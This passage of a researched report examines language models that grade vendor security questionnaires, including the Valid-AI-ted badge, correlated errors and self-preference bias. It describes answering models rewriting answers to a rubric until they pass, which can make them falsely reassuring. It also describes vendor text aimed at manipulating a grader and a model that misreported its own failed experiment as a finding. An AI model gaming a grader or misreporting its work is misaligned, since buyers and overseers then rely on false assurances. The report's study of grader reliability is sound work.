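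Three legal experts, from a team of six law students, law graduates and lawyers, scored each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely). Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. One credit-scoring excerpt received scores of 1, 5 and 5. Much of the disagreement came from two experts, one unusually strict and one unusually generous, and alpha rises to 0.786 without them. The researchers kept all the scores and judged the models against the median of the three for each excerpt.

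They measured each model's agreement with that median using weighted kappa. Ordinary kappa starts with the share of cases in which two graders agree, A, and corrects it for the share expected by chance, C:

kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C)

The best small model that Negi and colleagues tested on company policies in 2026 had a kappa of 0.528 with the auditors. That formula works for yes-or-no verdicts, but on a five-point scale it would treat a one-point difference as seriously as a four-point one. The weighted version that Marino and colleagues used squares the differences, so a four-point gap counts sixteen times as much as a one-point gap:

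weighted kappa = 1 − (observed average squared difference / average squared difference expected by chance)

For example, if the observed figure is 0.5 and random pairing of the same scores would give 3.5, weighted kappa is about 0.86. The table shows results for five of the ten models, all from the 2025 test. It also gives the rank correlation, which measures only whether a model put the excerpts in the same order as the experts.

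| Model | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation | Scored above experts | Scored below experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.856 | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.838 | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 0.829 | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.842 | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.798 | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's grades were within one point of the experts' median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. Its score of 0.863 is not directly comparable with the experts' 0.651, because taking the median reduces the effect of any one expert's unusual grades. A separate test used 60 excerpts to check whether a model could stand in for an individual expert. Gemini passed for all three experts in the test, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed for two, and the other seven models passed for none.

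A model can rank excerpts well and still grade them leniently. GPT-4o had the second-best rank correlation of the ten models, yet it scored above the experts on 42.5 percent of excerpts. When o3 mini's score differed from the experts', it was almost always higher. But five of the ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored slightly below the experts on average, and the most lenient models were older or smaller ones.

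One limitation is that the excerpts were invented, since real documentation is usually confidential. The experts generally found them plausible, but a single model wrote them, so they may be more uniform than what companies write, and some graders may favor machine-written text. Marino and colleagues also gave the models one excerpt at a time, while a real assessor can ask questions.

No published study appears to compare the grades given by the leading models of 2026 with experts' grades. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a system sorts machine-written scenarios by risk level, but does not compare it with expert graders. The older scores probably understate how well current models read documents. They are less informative about leniency, since even the strongest 2025 models gave low risk ratings in the study by Pinto and colleagues.

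### Whether models apply the rule and question the answer

A grader can agree with experts without relying on the buyer's rule. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) gave five older open models cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy, each with the relevant rule. They then deleted the rule, swapped it for one from another area, or reversed its obligations by changing "must" to "must not". On average, the models changed their verdicts in 5 percent of cases after deletion, 8 percent after a swap and 7 percent after a reversal. The four general-purpose models were right about 90 percent of the time with the rule in place, and deleting it changed their accuracy by less than 4 percentage points.

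Sadhu and colleagues attribute much of this to easy cases, in which the facts alone made the verdict clear. In a smaller set, a model needed the rule to reach the right verdict. The rule's text also mattered in AIReg-Bench, where GPT-4o's weighted kappa fell from 0.775 to 0.654 when the researchers withheld the AI Act's articles. The risk for a buyer is greatest when its requirement is unusual. If a hospital requires vendors to delete data within 7 days and a vendor promises 30, a model that relies on common practice may pass the answer.

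Models may also accept reassuring claims too readily. The evidence comes from software security. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to find vulnerable code using notes from an analysis tool, some of which falsely stated that a missing safety check was present. DeepSeek's chat model found 75 percent of the vulnerable functions when the notes were true and 64 percent when they gave this false assurance. But when the notes falsely claimed that a repaired function lacked a check, the model correctly cleared it more often, apparently because it looked for the check and found it.

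The researchers repeated the test with seven newer models, including versions of Alibaba's Qwen from June and July 2026. False assurances reduced detection by 13 to 19 points in four of them. These models ran with their reasoning mode turned off, so they might do better in normal use. But they also had the code and could have checked each note against it. A model grading a questionnaire answer such as "yes, we encrypt all backups" usually has only the vendor's documents to check it against.

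Separating the checking from the scoring may help. When Liu and Gao had models verify each note in its own step and then showed them the notes that had failed, one model's accuracy under false assurances rose by 12 points. Another's rose by about half as much, which could have been chance. A buyer could similarly have the model compare each answer with the attached SOC 2 report before it assigns any score. Access to source documents matters for this kind of checking. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated a supply chain and had a model trace faults that none of the participants' reports had correctly located. The model succeeded in 4 percent of cases when working from the reports and in 60 percent when working from the original documents.

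### Correcting a lenient grader

If a model ranks answers well and is always lenient by the same amount, the buyer can adjust its scores. The data from Pinto and colleagues partly support this approach, since the five answers that the models rated riskiest on average were also the five that the professionals rated riskiest. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) also found similar rankings when 26 payment professionals and several models scored written assessments of merchant risk, though there were only five assessments.

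Adjusting the scores works less well further down the list. The models' combined average reaches 3 on only 3 of the 18 answers. Adding the 1.66-point gap to every rating raises that to 12, but the professionals' averages reach 3 on 17. Two of the five answers it still misses are borderline, with a professional average of exactly 3.0. Another is the hardware inventory, which the professionals ranked joint sixth for risk and the models ranked second to last. Any fixed adjustment large enough to bring it to a reviewer's attention would bring almost every other answer too. The test also favors the adjustment, because the adjustment was calculated from the same ratings it corrects.

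Telling the model to be stricter can make it less lenient but also reduce its agreement with the experts. When Marino and colleagues changed GPT-4o's instructions from "rigorous but fair" to "harsh but fair", its scores went from an average of 0.46 points above the experts' to 0.13, but its weighted kappa fell from 0.775 to 0.722 and its rank correlation from 0.842 to 0.791. The harsher instruction lowered some scores that were already right. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score would preserve their order but would also lower correct scores. For example, o3 mini grades leniently but still matched the experts exactly on 44 percent of excerpts, and a one-point deduction would make all of those scores wrong.

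A correction based on one test may shift grades the wrong way on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro was on average the strictest of the ten models in AIReg-Bench, yet its risk ratings in the study by Pinto and colleagues were less than half the professionals'. The two tasks differed in many ways, including the scale and the material. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models graded essays more harshly than people did. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), rewording the essay rubric changed which models were strictest, so a buyer that edits its rubric may need a new correction.

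The evidence therefore supports using a grading model to decide which answers a person reads first, but not using a fixed pass mark that the buyer hasn't checked against its own experts. To set a safer cutoff, a buyer could have its specialists grade a few hundred past answers without seeing the model's scores, then choose a cutoff that catches nearly all the answers they would escalate. It would need to check important questions separately, because a model could do well on average and still miss problems on one question, such as the hardware inventory. It would also have to repeat these checks whenever it changed the model, the questions or the rubric, and sooner if vendors could resubmit answers until they passed.

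The resulting cutoff may save less work than the buyer hoped. In the study by Pinto and colleagues, a buyer who wanted to catch all 17 answers that the professionals rated at 3 or more would have to escalate every answer that the models scored above 1.1 on average. A person would then read 17 of the 18 answers.

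## Public badges for AI governance that are scored by machine

The Cloud Security Alliance's Valid-AI-ted service uses a language model to score the questionnaires that vendors submit to the Alliance's public registry. Vendors that pass get a badge to show their customers. A scoring mistake can mislead anyone who consults the registry, so it can affect more people than a mistake by a buyer's own grading model.

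### From submission to badge

A vendor fills out a CAIQ for a cloud service or an AI-CAIQ for an AI service and submits it through the Cloud Security Alliance's online platform (Cloud Security Alliance, *Get Listed or Manage Your Listing*). A language model then scores the answers using a rubric based on the Alliance's guidance for implementing each control. Within minutes the vendor receives a private report with a score for each question and each domain, or subject area, and advice on what to improve. A vendor that passes gets a badge on its registry entry and can display it on its own website. One that fails can revise its answers and try again. At launch, the service cost non-members $595 and was free for members (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025).

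The registry publishes a vendor's level, badges and submitted documents, so buyers can read the answers, but only the vendor receives the report with the scores. For example, the entry for a company called Valkit.ai lists a "ValidAIted CAIQ Self-assessment" under STAR Level 1.

Vendors can choose whether to publish their scores. RegScale, which sells compliance software, announced in November 2025 that its CAIQ had scored 97.7 percent. A vendor that barely passed has little reason to publish its score, so the advertised scores are probably higher than the typical one. A vendor can also score very high despite a serious gap. On a form with 320 equally weighted questions, a vendor could get no marks on seven and still score almost 98 percent.

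### What a pass means

The Alliance's announcements mention a passing score but don't give the number. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) published its fullest description of the criteria in November 2025, when it extended the service to the AI-CAIQ. The badge means that a self-assessment has met the Alliance's benchmarks for "completeness, clarity, and governance maturity". The Alliance bases these benchmarks on its guidelines for implementing and auditing AI controls.

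A model can judge completeness and clarity by reading the form. For example, a bare "Yes" to the AI-CAIQ question "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" is hard for a buyer to use. The answer "Yes. Our head of compliance reviews them each January and records the changes" is more complete, and a buyer can ask to see the record. Governance maturity, however, describes how the company works, so the model has to infer it from what the company has written.

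The Alliance calls the badge service an "automated quality check" of self-assessments, which fits a tool that reads answers. But it also claimed at launch that a pass shows the vendor has achieved "a robust security baseline", and it repeated this when the service won an industry award (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). A pass can show this only if the answers are true, and a well-written form is weak evidence that they are.

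The Alliance also calls the scoring objective and accurate, but cites no comparison with human assessors in its announcements. Other models have sometimes graded more leniently than experts, so a buyer can't assume that a pass from Valid-AI-ted matches what a specialist would decide.

### From an optional check to a Level 2 requirement

Valid-AI-ted began in June 2025 as an optional check on cloud vendors' self-assessments, and Google Cloud earned the first badge. In October the Alliance launched STAR for AI, a version of its registry program for AI services. On November 20 the Alliance opened Level 2 of that program and began scoring the AI-CAIQ by machine. Microsoft and the customer service software maker Zendesk were the first to reach Level 2.

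The first version of Level 2 required an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed AI-CAIQ and a Valid-AI-ted score. Zendesk's security chief said that Level 2 gave customers "clear, independently validated assurance" of how the company manages AI. That was reasonable for the company's system for managing AI, which an outside auditor had examined, but a language model did the only required review of the 300 or so questionnaire answers.

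The Alliance has since given auditors a larger role. *Cloud Security Alliance launches verified AI assurance level* (Catugal, 2026) reported the new structure as a launch in November 2026, although Level 2 was already a year old. A vendor can now qualify through ISO/IEC 27001 certification, ISO/IEC 42001 certification, both, or a SOC 2 examination. On each route, the vendor works with an outside firm to extend the audit to the AI Controls Matrix, the framework behind the AI-CAIQ. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Submission Guide* (2026) also requires the auditor to make the submission on the certification routes. A Level 2 listing from late 2025 may therefore have had less outside examination than a new one.

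All four routes still require an AI-CAIQ that has passed through Valid-AI-ted. The Cloud Security Alliance has no such rule for ordinary cloud services, which need only submit a CAIQ alongside the audit to reach Level 2. A language model can therefore delay an AI vendor that has satisfied its auditors, though probably not for long, because the vendor can keep trying.

### The arithmetic of trying again

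Under the launch terms, members could submit as often as they liked, and non-members could resubmit up to ten times. That gave a non-member eleven submissions for $595, or about $54 each.

Suppose a vendor has a 20 percent chance of passing on each try, and that each result is independent of the others, like rolls of a die. The chance of failing all eleven times is 0.8 multiplied by itself eleven times, or about 0.09. The vendor therefore has a 91 percent chance of passing at least once. For any chance of passing p and number of tries n, the formula is:

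chance of at least one pass = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A Cloud Security Alliance pricing page gives the limit as ten attempts within a year, which would make the figure 89 percent. The table includes 50 attempts to show the possible effect of having no limit.

| Chance of passing on one try | 3 tries | 11 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 14% | 43% | 92% |
| 20% | 49% | 91% | over 99.9% |
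| 50% | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

But real tries are not independent. If a vendor submits the same form twice, the model reads the same answers and will probably give similar scores. Some scores may change by chance, but over a long form most of those changes cancel out. Suppose the overall score, out of 100, is a plain average of 320 question scores, and each question's score varies randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard deviation of the average would be 10/√320, or about 0.56 points.

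With those invented numbers, a form that deserves 79.5 would have about a 19 percent chance of passing on one try and about a 90 percent chance of passing at least once in eleven. A form that deserves 78 would have about a 0.2 percent chance in eleven tries. Resubmitting an unchanged form therefore helps almost only vendors just below the line. Luck would matter more if the Alliance also required a minimum score in each domain, because a domain has far fewer questions to average over.

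Most vendors will revise their answers between tries, which matters much more than luck. If the feedback raises a vendor's chance of passing from 20 percent on the first try to 30, 40 and 50 percent on the next three, the vendor has an 83 percent chance of passing within four tries, compared with 59 percent if the chance stayed at 20 percent on each try.

### What vendors do with the feedback

The Alliance presents resubmission as a way for vendors to improve, and sometimes it will be. Suppose a vendor learns from the report that its answer about access reviews leaves out how often they happen. The vendor may discover that nobody has done one for a year and start doing them every quarter, which makes its customers safer. If it already does the reviews, it can add the dates, which makes a true answer more useful. But it can also type "quarterly" and change nothing else. The new answer could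 read the same in all three cases and earn the same score. Attaching a record of the latest review would help distinguish them, if the record is genuine and the rubric gives credit for it.

The company with the translation supplier faces the same choice. Suppose it enters its answer to question 212, "No. We do not use customer data to train AI models," on a form that Valid-AI-ted scores, and the feedback is that the answer should cover suppliers. If the sales team forwards this feedback to whoever manages supplier contracts, that person may read the translation supplier's terms, find that they allow training, and opt out. If the team instead gives the feedback to its answering model, the model may write, "No. Neither we nor our suppliers use customer data to train AI models, and we review suppliers' terms every year." This answer would probably score higher because it is clearer and more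 complete, but it is also more explicitly false about suppliers and includes an invented yearly review.

Feedback could also discourage candor. The Alliance has allowed "YES" answers that document a gap. If the model gives these fewer marks than an unqualified "YES", the easiest way to raise the score is to delete the mention of the gap. The Alliance could prevent this by giving full marks for a well-documented gap, but it hasn't explained in its announcements how such gaps affect the score.

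### Selling the rubric

The Alliance also offers its scoring rubric and prompts to companies that sell compliance software, as part of a license for its cloud controls framework. In the launch-day post *Valid-AI-ted*, the Alliance's chief executive, Reavis (2025), invited these companies to build the scoring into their products "before your competitors do". He expected the rubric to help vendors present their security to customers, help buyers assess risk, and let consultants do the same assessments for clients.

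Sharing a rubric lets vendors find out what a useful answer contains before they write one. A buyer whose software includes the rubric can apply the same standard to forms that never reach the registry. Licensees can also examine the Alliance's criteria and challenge bad ones.

But a vendor whose software contains the rubric and prompts can practice in private. Its answering model drafts the form, a language model scores it using a copy of the grading prompts, and the answering model rewrites the weakest answers until the form passes. The vendor then submits once, so the limit of ten resubmissions has no effect on it. The vendor's grading model might differ from the Alliance's and give slightly different scores, but the vendor can allow for that by aiming well above the pass mark.

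All of this can happen without anyone intending to deceive. A software company could reasonably advertise the feature as a way to improve answers, and a busy employee could approve each rewrite because it sounds more professional than the last.

### How the score loses its meaning

A detailed answer is useful evidence that a vendor operates a control as long as vendors that operate it find such an answer easier to write. A company that reviews access rights every quarter can look up the dates and the name of the person responsible, while a company that doesn't would have to make them up, which many people are unwilling to do. A language model given the rubric makes detailed answers easy for both companies to produce.

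An invented example shows how quickly this can weaken a score. Suppose that 50 of 100 vendors review access every quarter. At first, 40 of those 50 give a detailed answer, and so do 10 of the 50 that don't do the reviews. A buyer who reads a detailed answer can then be 80 percent confident that the vendor does the reviews (40 out of 50). Then every vendor buys software that writes to the rubric. Now 48 of the vendors that do the reviews give a detailed answer, and so do 45 of those that don't. The buyer's confidence should fall to 52 percent (48 out of 93), barely above the 50 percent of all vendors that do the reviews. The average score has gone up, although no vendor has changed its practices.

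No published study appears to have tested whether this has happened to Valid-AI-ted, but experiments with other automated graders show that wording can affect results even when the content is no better. In Deußer and colleagues' 2026 test, vague answers written without any documents scored almost as well as answers written with them. A rubric that rewards complete answers should penalize vagueness, but it may then reward confident detail that is false. Liu and Gao's 2026 experiments are closer to that problem. False assurances misled several models that could have checked the code, and Valid-AI-ted has much less to check an answer against.

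Vendors could also manipulate a grading model, for example by including text meant to influence the model rather than inform a reader.

In the HECVAT, the questionnaire that American universities use, a spreadsheet automatically scores answers that it can compare with a set response, but free-text answers count only after a human reviewer has evaluated them. Good writing can fool the reviewer too, but the reviewer can ask a question that the vendor hasn't prepared for. However, each university has to find someone to read the answers, which is the work that the Alliance wants to automate.

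### The case for the badge

The Alliance reasonably argues that a machine-scored self-assessment is better than an unscored one. When it launched the service, its registry held more than 4,000 assessments, and the Alliance acknowledged that the quality of vendors' answers varied widely and that customers had to interpret them. According to Reavis, vendors had previously waited weeks for manual spot checks. A model can read every form in minutes and apply the same rubric to each. It should be good at finding blank explanations, answers to the wrong question and unsupported "yes" answers. Fixing those problems saves buyers time even if the model can't detect a lie.

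The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes the Level 1 badge as automated validation "without a third-party audit" and directs vendors that want independent assurance to Level 2. *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001*, from the audit firm Linford & Co, likewise treats a Valid-AI-ted form as an enhanced version of Level 1.

The argument is weaker when buyers use the score to make decisions. Reavis predicted that they would soon filter the registry by score and called the result "a decision-ready metric". If they do, a threshold determines which vendors they consider at all, so vendors have a strong commercial reason to write for the rubric. Buyers are safer treating the badge as a reason to start reading a form than as a reason to skip reading it. A buyer might reasonably set aside forms that fail, since a vendor that can't produce a clear self-assessment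 after several tries probably has other problems. A pass is much less informative, because both a careful vendor and one with good writing software can get it.

In the longer term, Reavis wants Valid-AI-ted to continuously assess evidence that the registry draws from vendors' configuration settings, audit logs and monitoring systems. This would deal with part of the problem, because a vendor that scored badly on encryption could no longer raise its score just by rewriting a paragraph. It would have to turn encryption on or falsify its records. In November 2026 the Alliance still described Valid-AI-ted as a service that scores completed questionnaires.

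## Errors that the answering and grading models share

A grading model should catch the answering model's mistakes, but two models with similar training that read the same documents can make the same mistake. This makes a second model a weaker check than a second person working independently. A false answer gets through when the answering model writes it and the grading model misses it, so the expected number is:

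expected false acceptances = number of questions × share answered falsely × share of false answers the grader misses

Suppose a vendor answers 300 questions and gets 15 wrong. A grader that misses 20 percent of the wrong answers accepts 3 of them, while one that misses 60 percent because it shares the cause of the errors accepts 9. These miss rates are illustrative, and there appear to be no published measurements for questionnaires.

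The miss rate in the formula must be the rate for answers written by this vendor's model. A buyer could test its grader on false answers its own staff wrote, find a miss rate of 20 percent, and still face 60 percent on answers from a model closely related to the grader. Overall accuracy also hides the problem. A grader that approves all 285 true answers and misses 9 of the 15 false ones is right on 97 percent of the answers.

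### Weak models and false documents

Some errors go uncaught because the answering and grading models share a weakness. In the ReCon tests of company policies, several models mistook the text of an ISO requirement for the company's own policy. An answering model that makes this mistake reports a control that doesn't exist, and a grading model with the same weakness may approve the answer. The company's documents were accurate, so a person who read them closely, or a model without that weakness, could catch the error.

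Other misses come from false documents, such as a backup policy that a vendor left in its files after changing hosting companies. The answering model repeats the policy, and the grading model judges the answer supported. An experienced auditor who saw only the policy would accept the answer too. To catch the error, someone has to check another source, such as the hosting account.

Question 212 is about whether customer data is used to train any model. A careful reader could notice the gap in the cited policy, but would need the translation supplier's terms and the account settings to know that the answer was false.

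The cause matters because a better grader reduces only the misses that come from weak models. If d is the share of false answers that rest on false documents, and w is the share of the remaining false answers that the grader misses, then:

miss rate = d + (1 − d) × w

Suppose that 6 of the 15 false answers are based on false documents and that the grader misses a third of the other 9. It then accepts 6 + 3 = 9 false answers, or 60 percent, as in the earlier example. A grader with no weaknesses would still accept the 6 based on false documents. A buyer that later discovers a false answer can work out the cause by asking whether a careful specialist with the same documents would have caught it.

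### How often models make the same mistakes

The main experiments on shared errors used exam questions, résumés, forecasts and short texts, not vendor questionnaires, so applying their results to questionnaires is an inference.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. The data came from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the wrong answers matched 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if the models had picked at random from the three wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random picks. Models from the same company tended to match more often, and so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies.

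The researchers then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. Each judge inflated the grades of models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions. This task is closer to a questionnaire review because it compares a text with a set of requirements. They measured a model's error as the difference between its rating and a human's. For models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors correlated at about 0.65. That figure may be too high, since any oddity in the human ratings would look like an error that all the models share.

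Most of the errors that models share don't seem to come from mistakes in the answer key, although such mistakes could also make models appear to err together. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates and found that they erred on the same questions in the same direction. An audit flagged 5.5 percent of the questions as possibly having a wrong key, and removing those questions changed the models' average errors by only about 5 percent.

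In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's similarity to the one it grades affects its grading. They gave 39 models 8,707 exam questions twice, once as multiple choice and once without options. From the multiple-choice answers, they measured how much each pair of models' mistakes overlapped beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. Nine judge models then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

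All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Part of this correlation arose because the more similar models were often more accurate. But with accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, the largest Qwen 2.5 judge marked a small model from its own family as 71 percent correct and a larger Llama model as 67 percent correct, although the Llama model had scored 51 percent on the multiple-choice version and the small Qwen model only 41 percent.

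In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. A better answering model can therefore give fewer false answers while the grader misses a larger share of them. If a new answering model cuts the share of false answers from 5 to 2.5 percent, but the grader's miss rate rises from 20 to 40 percent because the two models now make more similar mistakes, the buyer still accepts 3 false answers in 300.

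In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one short text supported another, contradicted it or did neither. A grading model does much the same when it checks whether a policy passage supports an answer. A hundred people had already labeled each pair of texts, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs in the main test, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent.

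Kohli estimated that panels of people were about twice as independent as the panel of models. Using those same people's majority view as the answer key may have overstated their independence, but forecasting research also suggests that people's errors are less correlated than models' errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. People lose some independence if they read a model's verdict before forming their own.

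### Whether models favor their own writing

A grading model may also score text more leniently if it or a related model wrote that text, a bias that researchers call self-preference. This bias could have affected two of the tests described earlier, neither of which measured it. A model related to one of the answering models scored QuestSecure's answers, and a language model wrote the documents in AIReg-Bench.

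*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reports the experiment closest to questionnaire grading. Twelve models graded outputs against yes-or-no criteria. For two of the three sets of tasks, software could check whether the output met each criterion. The researchers measured how often a judge wrongly passed a failed criterion, then divided the rate for its own output by the rate for unrelated models' output. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. If a questionnaire grader had a ratio of 1.5 and wrongly passed 20 percent of the failed criteria in unrelated models' answers, it would wrongly pass 30 percent in its own.

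The ratios varied widely. On coding tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.78 and GPT-5's was about 20, although GPT-5's verdicts were right 97 percent of the time overall. On tests of whether a model followed instructions such as "no commas", 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. On medical conversations, where the reference was a majority vote of five models, Llama 4 Maverick was stricter with its own output than with others'.

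A high ratio can result from repeated errors rather than a model's preference for its own style. A model that misinterprets a programming task will write faulty code and may misinterpret the task again when it judges that code. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore recommends comparing how a judge treats its own wrong answers with how it treats wrong answers from an equally capable model.

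*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating favoritism. The researchers used four families of older open models and collected 9,312 judgments in which no model graded its own output. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in the same family than from the other three judges. Familiar wording seems to explain much of this difference. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it per word, and the effect shrank by 61 percent once the researchers accounted for predictability.

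If wording is the main cause of self-preference, the bias should weaken when there is little prose to judge. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with this. When models scored selections instead of written text, self-preference disappeared if the judges were not told who had made each selection, but labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score. Questionnaire answers are mostly prose, so hiding the author's identity may reduce self-preference less. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), an experiment on medical answers, judges favored their own answers even when they were not told who had written them, and revealing the author changed the bias by only about 8 percent.

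*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes made it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

There is less evidence about the leading models of late 2026. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. The test measured the quality of the models' work, not whether they favor it when grading. In an earlier round of the same project, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra overlooked its own mistake. It ran an experiment on other models with a length limit so low that 22 percent of runs returned no answer, then reported those failures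 as a key finding about the models. Epoch's tasks are research and design work, so neither result gives a miss rate for questionnaires.

### Using another developer's model

A buyer can choose a grading model from a different developer than the vendor's answering model, if the vendor will say which model it used. This should reduce favoritism toward familiar wording, but it reduces shared mistakes much less. In Kohli's main test, the average correlation between models' errors was about 0.44 for pairs from the same developer and 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

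A grading model of a different type from the answering model may share fewer of its errors than one that is only a different brand. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), models sorted political documents into categories. RoBERTa, an older type of language model, shared fewer errors with the newer models than they shared with one another. Of the documents that either RoBERTa or a newer model misclassified, about a quarter were misclassified by both. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared a specialized decision model with three language models and found much more overlap. On 82 of 83 errors that the decision model made confidently, the language models' median verdict was the same wrong answer.

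The grader could also use a different method, such as answering the question from the vendor's documents before it sees the vendor's answer. The closest evidence comes from software, where *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models write formal descriptions of what a program should do, either twice in one formal language or once in each of two others. When both descriptions were wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25 percent of the time with one language and 22 percent with two. On a second set of tasks, the figures were 10 percent with one language and 6 percent with two.

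### Using a panel of models

Kohli's results are discouraging for panels that decide by majority vote. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth depends on the number of judges, k, and the average correlation between their errors, r:

independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Because the nine judges' errors have a correlation of 0.39, the panel is worth only about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member alone. On two other sets of texts, the best member beat the panel. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* likewise found no panel that clearly beat the best single judge. A panel can still dilute one model's favoritism. In the experiment by Pombal and colleagues, a committee of models from five families reduced self-preference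 but did not eliminate it.

Panels look better if a single objection is enough to send an answer to a person. Suppose two graders each miss 20 percent of the 15 false answers, and their misses have a correlation of r. The chance that both miss the same false answer is:

chance that both miss = 0.2² + r × 0.2 × 0.8

If the graders were independent, 4 percent of the false answers would get past both, or 0.6 answers on average. With Kohli's correlation of 0.39, about 10 percent would, or 1.5 answers, which is still half as many as with one grader. But when an answer rests on a false document, both graders read the same false statement, so the second grader adds nothing.

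Using a panel of models creates more work for people. In Kohli's main test, the models disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 pairs. Many of the texts were deliberately ambiguous, so a panel might disagree less often about a clear yes-or-no control. A buyer would need to test a panel on its own forms before relying on it.

### Telling the grader to look for contradictions

A buyer could also instruct its grading model to look for contradictions rather than judge whether an answer seems adequate. No published study appears to have tested this on questionnaires, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Liu and Gao's experiments with vulnerable code suggest that a separate checking step can help. But the models in Kohli's test already reported too many contradictions. On the pairs that all nine models got wrong, about half of the errors were false reports of a contradiction, although contradiction was the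 correct label for only 16.5 percent of all pairs. A grader told to look for contradictions would probably report more false ones, and a second model might confirm them.

The instruction may also increase self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on criteria that describe a fault than on those that describe a merit, and "the answer contradicts the policy" describes a fault.

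A contradiction check is probably most useful across a whole form, because answering tools often draft each answer separately and can miss conflicts between them. Suppose the hospital group's form also asks for a list of suppliers that receive customer data, and the vendor names the translation service. A grader that reads both answers could check whether the "No" to question 212 covers that supplier. If the vendor never added the translation service to its list, the two answers agree and the check finds nothing.

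## From a written answer to the behaviour of the AI system: what can be checked directly

When all of a vendor's documents leave out the same fact, nobody can find it by comparing them. Someone has to examine the system itself, for example by reading its settings, testing its responses or getting proof of which model is running. Each of these checks supports a narrower claim than a questionnaire answer usually makes, so a buyer needs to know which check fits the question.

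### The links between an answer and the system

Suppose the hospital group's form also includes the question "Can the assistant reveal one patient's information to another?" and the vendor answers "No." The answer should reflect a policy, such as a rule that the assistant may look up only the records of the patient it is talking to. Engineers should have turned that rule into a database setting that blocks all other lookups. With the setting on, the assistant should be unable to give a patient a neighbor's test results, however the patient asks, and this should remain true after the next update.

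Someone who has only the vendor's documents can check whether the policy supports the answer, but not whether the engineers followed the policy. A screenshot of the database setting is better evidence, though it covers only one database on one day. A test report covers only the version and the requests that the testers tried. Documents can't show how the system will behave after its next update. At most, they can show that the vendor repeated its tests after previous updates.

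Auditors examine the system more directly than a grading model does, but much of their evidence is also records. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* instruct auditors to look for records of penetration tests or red teaming, in which specialists try to make a system misbehave. Such a record proves that a test took place, but the assistant may have failed it.

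### Why AI questions widen the gap

A database that blocks a lookup will normally block it every time, but a language model may occasionally mishandle a request it usually handles properly. If an assistant leaks information in 1 of every 500 conversations, a tester who tries 100 has an 82 percent chance of seeing no leak (0.998 multiplied by itself 100 times). At 10,000 conversations a month, the hospital could expect about 20 leaks. It should therefore ask whether the database enforces the rule or the vendor has only instructed the model to follow it.

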